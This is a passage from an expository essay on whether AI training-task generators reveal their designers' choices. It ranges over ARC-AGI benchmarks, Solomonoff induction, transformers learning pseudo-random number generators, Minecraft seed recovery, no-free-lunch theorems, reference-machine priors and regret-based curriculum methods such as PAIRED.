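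Solvers have exploited that overlap from the start. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2025, the winning team reached 24 per cent on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, with the help of synthetic puzzles.

The foundation, which runs the competitions, argues that leading AI developers have gone much further, whether or not they meant to. A developer can ask a language model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, a private one probably resembles something in the training data. The foundation believes this has weakened both of the earlier sets. Its published evidence is indirect. A model used ARC's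 colour code without being given it, which suggests that its training included a lot of ARC data, but not that imitation puzzles explain its score.

If the foundation is right, the handmade puzzles had something like a generating program, though nobody had written it down. Solvers did not need to recover it exactly, because an imitation that covered the same range of puzzles was good enough.

Scores alone can't show whether the generating program can be worked out from its output. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. The system's agents write a program for each puzzle, test it and revise the answers. They could be working out each rule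 from scratch or relying on what the underlying language model had already learned about such puzzles, and they probably do some of both.

### Measuring what two games share

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a small studio to design 135 games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. To make the designers' habits harder to learn, the foundation published only 25 of the games and gave the 110 private ones mostly different mechanics.

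The studio also tests whether a new game is too similar to an existing one. It compares the length of a single program that solves both games with the combined length of two programs that solve one each. If the single program is at least 50 per cent shorter, the games are probably too similar.

Suppose that two games each have a 400-line solution and that 300 of those lines are the same in both. A program for both games needs the 300 shared lines once, plus 100 lines for each game, or 500 in all. That is 37.5 per cent shorter than the 800 lines of the two separate solutions, so the pair counts as sufficiently different even though three-quarters of each solution also appears in the other.

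The threshold is in fact as lenient as it could be. If K(A) and K(B) are the lengths of the shortest solutions to each game and K(A,B) is the length of the shortest program that solves both, the saving is

1 − K(A,B) / (K(A) + K(B))

A program that solves both games also solves either one alone, so K(A,B) can't be smaller than K(A) or K(B). The larger of the two is at least half their sum, so the saving can never exceed 50 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only if the two solutions are equally long and solving both games takes no more code than solving one. Programs that people write can save more, because the separate versions may be longer than necessary, but the test mainly detects games that are nearly the same.

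The saving roughly measures the designer fingerprint that two games share. It can overstate the fingerprint, because two solutions might share a routine for finding the shortest path, which has nothing to do with the studio's habits. It can also miss part of the fingerprint, because a designer's favourite colours might appear in every game but in none of the solutions.

Comparing games in pairs also understates a widespread habit. If the same 100 lines appear in all 135 solutions of 400 lines, solving any two games together saves only 12.5 per cent of the lines, while solving all 135 together saves almost 25 per cent, taking 40,600 lines instead of 54,000. All the games share some features, including a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours, an easy first level that teaches the basics, and an absence of letters, numbers and familiar symbols.

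An early experiment by the foundation suggests that some of the games overlap more than others. Researchers built software to help language models play, using only three of the public games as a guide. With one piece of this software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game but stayed at 0 in another.

Since then, AI systems have become good at working out the program behind a single game. When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1 per cent on a measure that compares how many actions they take with how many a capable human beginner needs. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

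The most direct demonstration is Schema, a system that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a language model write a game's mechanism as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games without Schema and 95.35 per cent with it, though Schema also reran games that had gone badly and kept the better score. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached about 99 per cent.

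Players of these games can experiment, which makes reconstructing the program easier than it would be from output they couldn't control. But the program they reconstruct describes only one game. They can score highly on separate games without a model of how the studio invents them.

### How much a predictor loses by not knowing the generator

There is a general limit on how well a generator can hide from an ideal observer. Suppose the observer must predict a generator's output piece by piece, without knowing the program. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed in the 1960s that such an observer consider every possible program and give shorter ones more weight. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more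 than 1.

If P_p(x) is the probability that program p produces the output x, the observer gives x the probability

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)) · P_p(x)

The true generator, G, is one of the programs in this sum. If its length is L bits, it contributes 2^(−L) · P_G(x), and none of the other terms is negative. Therefore

M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) · P_G(x)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P_G(x) + L

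The left side is the observer's total log-loss on the output, and −log₂ P_G(x) is the total for an observer who knows the generator from the start. Not knowing the generator therefore adds at most L bits to the loss, however long the output gets. Ortega and colleagues gave the same kind of limit for a learner that doesn't know its task, whereas here the unknown is the generator.

A 10-kilobyte generator is 80,000 bits long, so the ideal observer's extra loss averages at most 0.08 bits per maze over a million mazes. Over 25 billion tasks, the size of XLand 2.0's pool, it averages at most about three millionths of a bit per task. More output from the same program gives the observer more evidence without adding to what it has to learn, so a designer cannot rely on quantity to hide the generator.

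The formula also shows how long a single decision can stay hidden. Suppose the check for a reachable exit in the four-square maze adds 25 characters, or 200 bits, to the program. The observer at first considers the program 2^200 times less likely to include the check than to omit it. Each solvable maze multiplies the odds in favour of the check by 4/3, or adds 0.415 bits of evidence, so the two versions are equally likely after about 482 mazes. Another 20 mazes bring the odds to 315 to 1. A decision that takes a lot of code and rarely affects a maze would stay hidden much longer.

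But this ideal observer can't exist, because it would have to weigh infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running. Even a version that considered only programs of exactly 80,000 bits would have 2^80,000 of them to weigh. A real network uses some shortcut, and the limit doesn't guarantee that the shortcut will find the generator.

An observer can predict mazes well without identifying the program that generates them. If two programs produce each maze with the same probability, they lead to the same predictions, and an observer can't distinguish them from any amount of output. Even someone who knows the program may be unable to predict the next maze. If the walls depend on fair coin tosses, the programmer can't predict the tosses, and an observer will eventually predict the walls as well as the programmer can.

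### Learning the generator without identifying any task

Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell (2015) show in *Bounds on the Minimax Rate for Estimating a Prior* that a learner can work out how a generator chooses tasks without first identifying the individual tasks. In their setting, each task is a rule that sorts examples into two classes, and a fixed prior determines how often each rule comes up. The learner sees only a few examples from each task. Yang and colleagues prove limits on how quickly the learner can estimate the prior, assuming that the prior is reasonably smooth.

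The number of examples per task equals the VC dimension of the set of rules, which measures how flexible the set is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

In a simple jumping game, for example, every level has one gap of unknown width. The player makes a single jump of random length, learns only whether it cleared the gap, and moves on to a new level. The VC dimension of the rules is 1, because any single jump can succeed or fail depending on the gap's width, but a long jump can't fail where a shorter one succeeds.

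A player can recover the full distribution of gap widths by making many jumps of different lengths, even though no single jump shows how wide a gap is. If 30 per cent of the jumps of length 0.4 succeed, then about 30 per cent of gaps are no wider than 0.4. With 10,000 such jumps, that estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Jumps of other lengths give the same kind of estimate for other widths.

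If each level has two gaps, the VC dimension is 2. A player who still gets only one jump per level can learn how wide each gap tends to be, but not whether a wide first gap usually comes with a wide second one. With two jumps per level, the player can learn this too, because they will test both gaps in some levels.

Hiding the details of each world is therefore a poor way to hide the generator. A robot controller might get only a rough estimate of friction in each episode and still end up, after millions of episodes, with weights that suit the range its engineers chose. But Yang and colleagues assume a learner that deliberately estimates the prior, and training on reward doesn't require a controller to do that.

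### Predicting the random numbers

A computer's random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that takes a seed and calculates a long series of numbers that look random. If a maze program uses one seed for its entire run, that seed determines all its "random" choices, and a slightly longer program that includes the seed describes everything it will ever produce.

Suppose the random-number routine adds 1,000 bits to the 80,000-bit maze program, and the seed adds 64. The ideal observer's total loss can never exceed 81,064 bits. If each maze involves 50 random bits, an observer who knew the rules but treated the numbers as truly random would pass that total after about 1,600 mazes. By then the ideal observer would have begun to predict individual mazes.

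Real networks can do this on a small scale. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, studied one of the simplest methods, the linear congruential generator. It calculates each number from the one before:

x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after division by the modulus, m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the series begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and visits all sixteen numbers before repeating. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 3, 2, 1, 0, although the series looks disorderly at first glance. When the modulus is a power of two and the series runs through every value, the lowest binary digit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on.

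The transformers learned to use this pattern. Tao and colleagues trained them on many series with different values of a and c, then tested them on values not used in training. For a modulus of 2,048, a one-layer network used numbers from 2, 4, 8 or more steps back. It copied the lower digits that had to repeat and combined information from several earlier positions to predict the higher ones. A two-layer network handled moduli up to 2^32, about 4.3 billion. Predicting a series with a modulus 16 times as large required only about twice as many numbers from the series.

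Predicting the numbers was harder when the network had not seen the modulus in training. A six-layer network could do it for moduli up to 2^16 (65,536), but networks with fewer than three layers did badly. In a smaller network, Tao and colleagues found one component that attended to the largest numbers so far in the series, which give a rough estimate of the modulus. They fed the network a series with a modulus of 2,048 and replaced that component's output with the output it gave for a modulus of 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. It had estimated the modulus, one of the generator's settings, from the series, and its predictions depended on that estimate.

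Many programs use stronger methods. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, which start with the same formula but shift, combine and rotate the binary digits and output only some of them. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, uses a generator of this type by default. Transformers with up to about 50 million parameters learned versions with moduli from 2^14 to 2^22, again with new values of a and c. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, they needed about ½√m numbers for a modulus of m, which is 128 for 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22.

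The network could still make accurate predictions when most of the output was hidden. In one test, it saw only the highest binary digit of each number from a linear generator with a modulus of 2^16. By the 256th digit, it predicted the next one correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Another network was trained on series from four types of generator at once. By the 128th number of a series, its internal activations distinguished all four types. The training data didn't label the types, but the best prediction depended on which type had produced the series.

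These results don't yet threaten full-sized generators. NumPy's has a modulus of 2^128, so the same rule would require about nine quintillion numbers. For moduli of 2^20 and above, networks failed to learn within the training budget unless they had first trained on smaller ones. Human cryptanalysts can do better if they know the method. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers the internal state of the full-sized version from 64 outputs, though the attack can take 20,000 hours of processor time.

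A transformer can in principle carry out other common methods too. Li and Zeng (2025) prove in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* that 17 layers are enough to simulate the Mersenne Twister, a generator with a very long period, if the network writes out intermediate steps. Their simulation experiments measured accuracy on the training data, so the results don't show that a network can discover the method and predict a new series.

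A learner in a simulated world has a harder task than these transformers because it sees only walls, enemies and objects whose positions depend on the numbers, not the numbers themselves. The seed also often changes between episodes. Even where the generator could be worked out, the learner needs an incentive to do so. In Procgen's Chaser, predicting the enemies' seeded turns would raise the score, but learning to avoid the enemies is much easier.

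### Recovering a seed from a picture

People have recovered the seeds of generated worlds from pictures of them. The video game Minecraft generates its landscape of hills, caves and trees from a seed, and players who know the seed can find out what lies in places they have never visited. In 2020, volunteers in a project called Minecraft@Home recovered the seeds behind two old images, a panorama from the game's title screen and a small picture called pack.png. They worked out the positions of blocks and other features in each image, then had many computers try seeds until one reproduced the scene.

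The search was feasible because the Java routine behind much of the landscape, a linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2^48, has only about 281 trillion possible seeds. If a picture shows exactly where a tree stands within a 16-by-16 area, only one seed in 256 will fit. Six such trees would in principle be enough to identify the seed, since 256^6 equals 2^48. In practice, the volunteers also had to work out where in the world the picture was taken.

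These players could read the rules in the game's code, so they searched for the seed. A learner that trains on thousands of worlds can instead pick up the rules, because they stay the same, but it can't learn much about any one seed before the seed changes.

### What secure random numbers would protect

Designers who worry about prediction can use a cryptographically secure generator. Its numbers also follow from a seed, but no practical method should be able to predict the next binary digit noticeably better than guessing. Mathematicians have not proved that any such generator exists, so its security depends on problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve. Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers could make progress on these problems. The seed also has to be long, because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an attacker who knows the program can try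 them all.

A long seed would stop players from working out the rest of a landscape from six trees, but the rules would be as visible as before. In the four-square maze, the check would still discard the sealed layout, and a learner would come to rely on the open exit just as quickly.

Numbers from a secure generator can't make the rules any harder to learn than truly random numbers would. If a practical learner discovered the check when the walls came from coin tosses but not when they came from the generator, anyone could use that learner to tell the two sources apart, and the generator would not be secure.

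A designer could also use cryptography to hide a rule. For example, the program could calculate the colour of the exit from the layout of the walls and a secret key, using a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The rule and its key might take only a few thousand bits to describe, so Solomonoff's ideal observer would learn the rule from a modest number of large mazes. The colours would look random to a real learner, as long as no layout came up twice.

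Here a simple program written by its developer leaves a regularity in its output that no practical solver could find, contrary to what Chollet assumed. But this works only for regularities that the learner doesn't need in order to play. The designer can't encrypt the fact that every exit is reachable, because the learner discovers it by reaching the exits.

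## Can a generator be so broad that it carries no choices?

Encryption hides a rule from learners that lack the key, but the designer still wrote the rule. A more ambitious designer would try to have no choices to hide, by picking a distribution in which no feature reflects a decision. One example is a distribution that makes every possible world equally likely.

### Equally likely on which scale?

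Suppose an engineer wants to vary the mass of a box between 0.1 and 10 kilograms without favouring any value. Sampling mass uniformly gives a 0.9/9.9, or about 9 per cent, chance of a box lighter than 1 kilogram. Sampling the logarithm of mass uniformly gives a 50 per cent chance, because 1 is ten times 0.1 and 10 is ten times 1.

The answer changes when the engineer describes the same boxes by a different quantity, such as the edge length of a solid cube or the acceleration that a fixed push would produce. Switching from kilograms to pounds doesn't change it, because that multiplies every mass by the same number.

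| Quantity that is uniform | Chance of a mass below 1 kg |
|---|---|
| Mass | 9% |
| Edge of a solid cube of one material | 32% |
| Logarithm of mass | 50% |
| Acceleration under a fixed push | 91% |

An observer who weighed a few hundred boxes could tell which of the four the engineer had used.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. He asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Three procedures fit the words "at random" equally well but give different answers. The chance is 1/3 if the two ends of the chord are random points on the circle, 1/2 if the chord crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

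Symmetry sometimes determines the distribution. Only one distribution over directions in space stays the same under every rotation, so an engineer who randomizes the direction of a push has an obvious choice. For mass, the engineer could ask that the distribution keep its shape when every mass doubles, which leads to the logarithmic scale. But this can hold exactly only if the range has no ends, and then the probabilities can't add up to 1, so someone has to choose limits. Extending the range to 0.01 to 100 kilograms would put half the boxes outside the old limits.

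Engineers can also let an algorithm find the most even-handed distribution. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, maximize the differential entropy of the simulator's parameters, which measures how widely a continuous distribution spreads:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Some domain randomization methods make the distribution of simulation parameters as broad as possible while the controller still succeeds in a set share of episodes. Engineers choose the required success rate, the rule for what counts as success, and the limits of each parameter. If the controller could succeed everywhere, the result would be a uniform distribution between those limits.

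The maximum-entropy distribution over a bounded range is uniform on whatever scale the engineers use, because differential entropy depends on the scale. For masses from 0.1 to 10 kilograms, the uniform distribution has higher entropy than the log-uniform one when entropy is measured over kilograms (2.29 versus 1.53 nats), but lower entropy when it is measured over the logarithm of mass (0.94 versus 1.53 nats).

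The same happens in an example Tiboni and colleagues use to illustrate their method, in which a cart has to hold its position on a frictionless slope at any angle from −90 to 90 degrees. If the angle is drawn uniformly, the force needed is less than half the cart's weight in a third of cases. That fraction rises to a half if the force is drawn uniformly instead.

A standard fix is to measure entropy relative to a base measure b, replacing log p(x) with log(p(x)/b(x)). The result no longer depends on the scale. But with no other constraint, the distribution that maximizes this relative entropy is b itself, so the engineer gets back the distribution they chose.

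### What a uniform distribution can teach

A finite list of tasks avoids the problem of scale, because once someone has drawn up the list, "each task is equally likely" means the same thing in any units. The no-free-lunch theorems show what a learner can gain from such a distribution.

If every possible way of labelling a finite set of inputs 0 or 1 is equally likely, every learner predicts the labels of unseen inputs with exactly 50 per cent accuracy on average. This is because for every labelling that fits the examples so far and has a 1 at some unseen input, another fits equally well and has a 0 there. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits the result to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer.

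A second theorem concerns search. Here a task is a function that assigns a value to each of finitely many places, and an algorithm looks at the places one at a time, never repeating one. Its performance can be any score computed from the values in the order it found them. Igel and Toussaint proved that all search algorithms have the same expected performance on every such score if and only if any two functions that take each value equally often are equally probable (result also given in Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*). When this condition holds, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than one that heads downhill.

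In the four-square maze, only the search theorem still applies once the generator checks for a reachable exit. Without the check, all four layouts are equally likely, so a learner that sees a wall on the right can infer nothing about the square below. With the check, a wall on the right guarantees an opening below, which violates the prediction theorem's conditions. The search theorem still holds because the two layouts with one wall remain equally probable, so looking right first and looking down first are equally good. A distribution can therefore give no search strategy an advantage and still reflect a designer's choice.

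A useful generator must favour some worlds over others, and somebody has to decide which. By the prediction theorem, if every possible world is equally likely, what the learner has seen of a world gives it no information about the rest. A grid of eight by eight squares, each open or blocked, has 2^64 layouts, and almost all of them look like random noise. According to a standard counting argument that Goldblum and colleagues cite, at most one in about 520,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than a plain list of the squares. Even a generator that makes all these layouts equally likely involves a few choices, since somebody chose 64 squares and two kinds of square.

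### Is a preference for simplicity anyone's choice?

One option is to favour simple tasks only slightly and build in no other preference. Everitt and colleagues argue that such a distribution favours structured functions without favouring any particular class of them. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar argument about the learner: data from very different fields tend to have short descriptions, so a flexible network with a soft preference for simplicity can learn in most of them.

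One experiment tested whether networks prefer simple sequences, using number sequences written as small formulas. The formulas were built from the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. A sequence's complexity was the length of its shortest formula. The language model GPT-3 gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly than its smaller ones.

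GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human writing. But when the team generated short binary sequences with untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights, simple repeating patterns were again exponentially more common than complicated ones. The team also fed tables of advertising clicks and flight delays to a small image network, turning each column into a pixel. The network still predicted well, even though it was designed for data in which neighbouring pixels are related, and in these tables they weren't.

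These experiments are good evidence that a mild preference for simplicity helps a lot with prediction. It helps much less with search. Everitt and colleagues prove that simplicity-weighted tasks offer a free lunch, but a small one, since under weak assumptions no computable algorithm does much better than random search. One reason is that simple tasks can be hard to search. A world with a single reward hidden in one of a million squares takes about 20 bits to specify, but the learner may have to visit half a million squares to find the reward.

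Simplicity helps hide a designer because almost anyone who writes a short program will produce regular worlds, as will most physical processes, so regularity doesn't point to a particular author. But someone has to choose how to measure simplicity. The prime numbers have no short description in the language of formulas that Goldblum and colleagues used, but they become one of the simplest sequences available if the language gains an instruction for "the next prime". An untrained GPT-2 also carries choices, because people designed its architecture and decided how to draw its random weights.

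### Choosing the reference machine

Solomonoff's method, which weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length, is the most general version of this preference for simplicity. It also describes a generator that picks each bit of a program by coin toss, runs the program, and uses its output as the task. Any task a computer could produce has some chance of appearing.

The method needs a computer to run the programs on. Theorists use a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other when given a suitable translator program. There are infinitely many such machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x on machine U, the invariance theorem says that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c with

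|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

The constant is at most the length of the longer translator, and it doesn't depend on x. For an output a billion bits long, a constant of 1,000 bits is negligible, but tasks for a learner can be much shorter. A plain list of the squares in an eight-by-eight maze takes 64 bits, so a constant of 1,000 allows almost any ranking of mazes by simplicity. If a spiral corridor takes a 5-bit instruction on one machine and 45 bits on another, programs that draw a spiral will come up about a trillion times as often on the first machine.

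Müller gives an extreme case in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. A sensible universal machine produces a given string s of a million random bits with a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest as the first machine would. The second machine is also universal, and each of the first machine's programs needs just one extra bit to run on it, but it prints s more than half the time.

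Müller tried to remove the choice of machine by averaging over all machines. He reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. For example, the sensible machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the strange one, which needs only one bit to imitate the sensible one. He considered a random walk in which each machine turns into machines that it can imitate, hoping that the walk would spend most of its time at the natural ones. But the walk doesn't settle, because some chains of machines keep imitating slightly altered copies of themselves, and it can drift along such a chain forever.

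Restricting the walk to certain sets of machines gives stable probabilities, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues that every other attempt will fail too, because one can always rename the outputs by swapping one string for another, and the mathematics does not determine which names are natural.

A prediction algorithm with an odd reference machine recovers after a fixed penalty c, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that has to act may never recover. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

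Their "dogmatic prior" starts from any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". It gives a large weight to an environment that looks ordinary while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. The ordinary environments together get a smaller weight, ε times as large. While the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so its belief in the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected value of breaking the rule is at most ε/(1 + ε).

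With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99 per cent sure of the punishment and expects to earn less than 0.01 by disobeying. It will therefore obey any rule from which it expects more than 0.01, even if another way of behaving would earn close to 1. The dogmatic machine is not very exotic, since a 7-bit translator lets it run the ordinary machine's programs. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which all actions look equally good throughout a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

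A designer who drew training worlds from a dogmatic distribution would have made a major decision that an obedient agent could never detect within one lifetime. Extra exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough would have to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also consider admitting only machines that short programs can translate to and from a reference machine, but then someone must choose the reference machine.

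### Training on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, built a practical version of Solomonoff's generator. Their machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, raise or lower the number there, mark the two ends of a loop, and print. They generated programs by sampling instructions at random, and ran each one for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained several kinds of network to predict the output symbol by symbol, over 500,000 training steps of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences.

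Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks had a lower loss than a rough estimate based on the length of the program behind each sequence, although they never saw the programs. The transformers also did somewhat better than random guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks they hadn't trained on, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The team says it can't guarantee that the networks come close to Solomonoff's ideal.

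BrainPhoque's output shows many of the team's decisions, even though BrainPhoque can in principle print the works of Shakespeare. It uses 17 symbols because the 15 test tasks do. The trained transformers' predictions deteriorate very quickly after the 256th symbol, so an observer could infer the 256-symbol length limit from where they fail.

The team's taste came in as well. Only about 0.02 per cent of random programs printed anything they considered interesting. They filtered out the boring sequences and fitted a simple statistical model to the programs that remained. Sampling new programs from this model raised the share of interesting ones to 2.5 per cent, partly by making the print instruction almost twice as common. (The published networks had trained on the original, unfiltered mix.)

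Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, sampling programs from a biased distribution has the same effect as generating them with fair coin tosses on a different universal machine, so the generator remains universal. They welcome this result because it lets designers steer the generator towards tasks that people care about. It also means that favouring interesting sequences is the same kind of decision as choosing a reference machine, and a generator can be universal and still reflect either choice by its designer.

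The conditions exclude some preferences for simplicity as too strong. If each extra bit makes a program a quarter as likely, instead of half as likely, the weights no longer form a proper probability distribution over endless programs. The resulting predictor goes wrong even on a series of fair coin tosses. However long the series runs, it still sometimes assigns a probability below 1/3 to the symbol that comes next.

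Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how well the theory survives when a network only approximates the ideal predictor, as every real network does. Their study is purely mathematical. Let η be the network's average extra log-loss over a whole sequence, in bits, and let w be the share of one particular environment in the training distribution. They prove that the network's total squared prediction error in that environment is at most about

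1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For a perfect predictor, η is zero and only the logarithm remains. An environment with a share of 2^(−20), about one in a million, then has a limit of 22. If η is 0.01, the limit rises to about 11,500. But averaged over all environments, weighted by share, imperfection adds less than 0.01 to the error.

The worst case can occur. In the proof, coin tosses replace the network's next thousands of predictions after an opening that the training distribution produces very rarely. The average loss barely changes because the opening is so rare, but in the one environment that always begins that way, the network guesses for thousands of steps.

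This makes the choice of reference machine more important than the invariance theorem suggests. If designers train a network on the output of one machine and test it on tasks drawn from another, Li and Teng bound the extra error at order c + 4^c · η. With c at 10 bits, that is about 10 for a perfect predictor (η = 0), but with η = 0.01 the second term alone is about 10,500. These are upper limits, and a network may do far better. But they allow a network to do very well on average while failing badly on whatever its designers' machine rarely produces, and the pattern of failures could help an observer work out which machine they used.

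### Mixing the work of many teams

If no single generator is free of choices, designers might combine many generators, but this may only dilute the choices rather than cancel them out. Suppose twenty teams independently write maze generators, and each training maze comes from a team picked at random. One team always puts the exit to the east, while the other nineteen use all four directions equally. East then comes up 28.75 per cent of the time instead of 25. A single maze gives almost no evidence of this bias, but it would be detectable across 10,000 mazes, where the standard error is less than half a percentage point.

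If several teams had opposing habits, some would cancel completely. Mixing works best against such arbitrary preferences, where one team's choice is as likely as its opposite. It works less well against habits that occur together. Suppose the eastern team also makes every corridor three squares wide, which happens in a fifth of the other teams' mazes, and puts a torch beside every exit, which happens in a tenth. Before looking at a maze, an observer gives that team a 5 per cent chance of having made it. Seeing an exit to the east and corridors three squares wide raises this to 51 per cent, and also seeing a torch beside the exit raises it to 91 per cent.

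A mixture can therefore make a team's style more visible to the learner, because the style now varies from one maze to the next and recognizing the team early helps predict the rest of the maze. Li and Teng also show that, for tasks that make up a share λ of the training data, the extra error compared with a predictor made for those tasks alone is of order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ. With twenty equal teams and η = 0.01, this is 4.3 + 0.2, so the learner loses very little by not knowing in advance whose maze it is in. With a thousand teams, it is about 10 + 10. Very large mixtures may hide individual teams from an imperfect learner, but only by making it worse at their mazes.

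An organizer could break up the styles by taking the walls from one team's program, the exits from another's and the decorations from a third. The torches would then no longer be a clue to the corridors. But the parts would have to fit together, so the teams would need a common format, which somebody would have to design.

If every team's generator gives every maze a certain property, every maze in the mixture has it too, whatever the weights. Even teams that have never met may share many assumptions. They will probably all make sure that the exit can be reached, reward the learner for reaching it, and choose mazes that can be learned with a practical amount of training. If they write physics simulators, unsupported objects will mostly fall, and objects will still be there when the learner looks away. Some of these agreements come from the teams' similar education and software, and others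 from what any useful training world needs. Adding teams would reduce the first kind only if the organizer looked for people with different backgrounds and tools.

The organizer could also recruit a twenty-first team and ask it to leave out the check for a reachable exit. About 1.2 per cent of all four-square training mazes would then have no path to the exit. A learner that found the right-hand square blocked would find the lower one blocked as well about 3.5 per cent of the time. Whether it learned to look before stepping down would depend on the penalty for looking compared with the penalty for walking into a wall, and the organizer would have to set both.

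## Do generators that adapt to the learner remove the designer's decisions?

An organizer who mixes twenty teams' generators still has to decide how often to use each one. An algorithm could instead choose each new world based on the learner's performance. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) objects that plain randomization requires "arbitrary distributional assumptions" and argues that training worlds should adapt automatically to whatever the learner can learn most from. Jiang's goal is to train more capable learners, not to hide a designer. But if the method works as hoped, no person chooses how often each kind of world appears, so those frequencies can't reveal a person's choice.

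### Choosing levels by regret

In unsupervised environment design, developers supply a simulator with some parameters left blank, such as the positions of the walls, and a second program, the teacher, fills them in. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the teacher as maximizing a score that depends on the learner's current behaviour. Domain randomization is the special case in which the score is the same for every world. More recent teachers often maximize regret, the learner's shortfall from the best achievable return:

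regret(π, θ) = V_θ(π\*) − V_θ(π)

Here θ is the level's parameters, π is the learner's policy, π\* is the best possible policy for that level, and V_θ is the expected total reward.

Usually nobody knows the best policy, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a second learner as a stand-in. Its method, PAIRED, trains three networks: a builder, the learner itself and a comparison learner. The builder makes a level. In a maze, it places the player, then the exit, then the walls one at a time. Both learners play the level several times, and the program estimates regret as the comparison learner's best return minus the learner's average return. The builder and the comparison learner receive this number as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.

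Suppose that faster solutions earn more reward and the builder can choose among four levels. In an empty room, the learner and the comparison learner both earn 0.9, and in a sealed maze both earn nothing, so the regret is zero in each case. In a maze with one corner, the comparison learner earns 0.8 and the learner earns nothing, so the regret is 0.8. In a long winding maze, the comparison learner earns 0.3 and the learner again earns nothing, so the regret is 0.3. The builder therefore does best with the one-corner maze, which is the easiest level that the learner fails. Once the learner has mastered corners, the builder has to find a harder level.

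Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. Learners trained with PAIRED solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts and another called Maze in 18 per cent. Those trained on randomly placed walls never solved either. Those trained with a builder that only tried to minimize the learner's reward solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of attempts and never solved Maze.

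PAIRED does not need to check that the exit is reachable. The sealed layout of the four-square maze produces no regret, so the builder is not rewarded for making it, and a learner would still come to expect an open exit. That regularity now comes from the designers' decision to reward the builder for regret. If they had rewarded it for the learner's failures, it would have tended to seal every maze.

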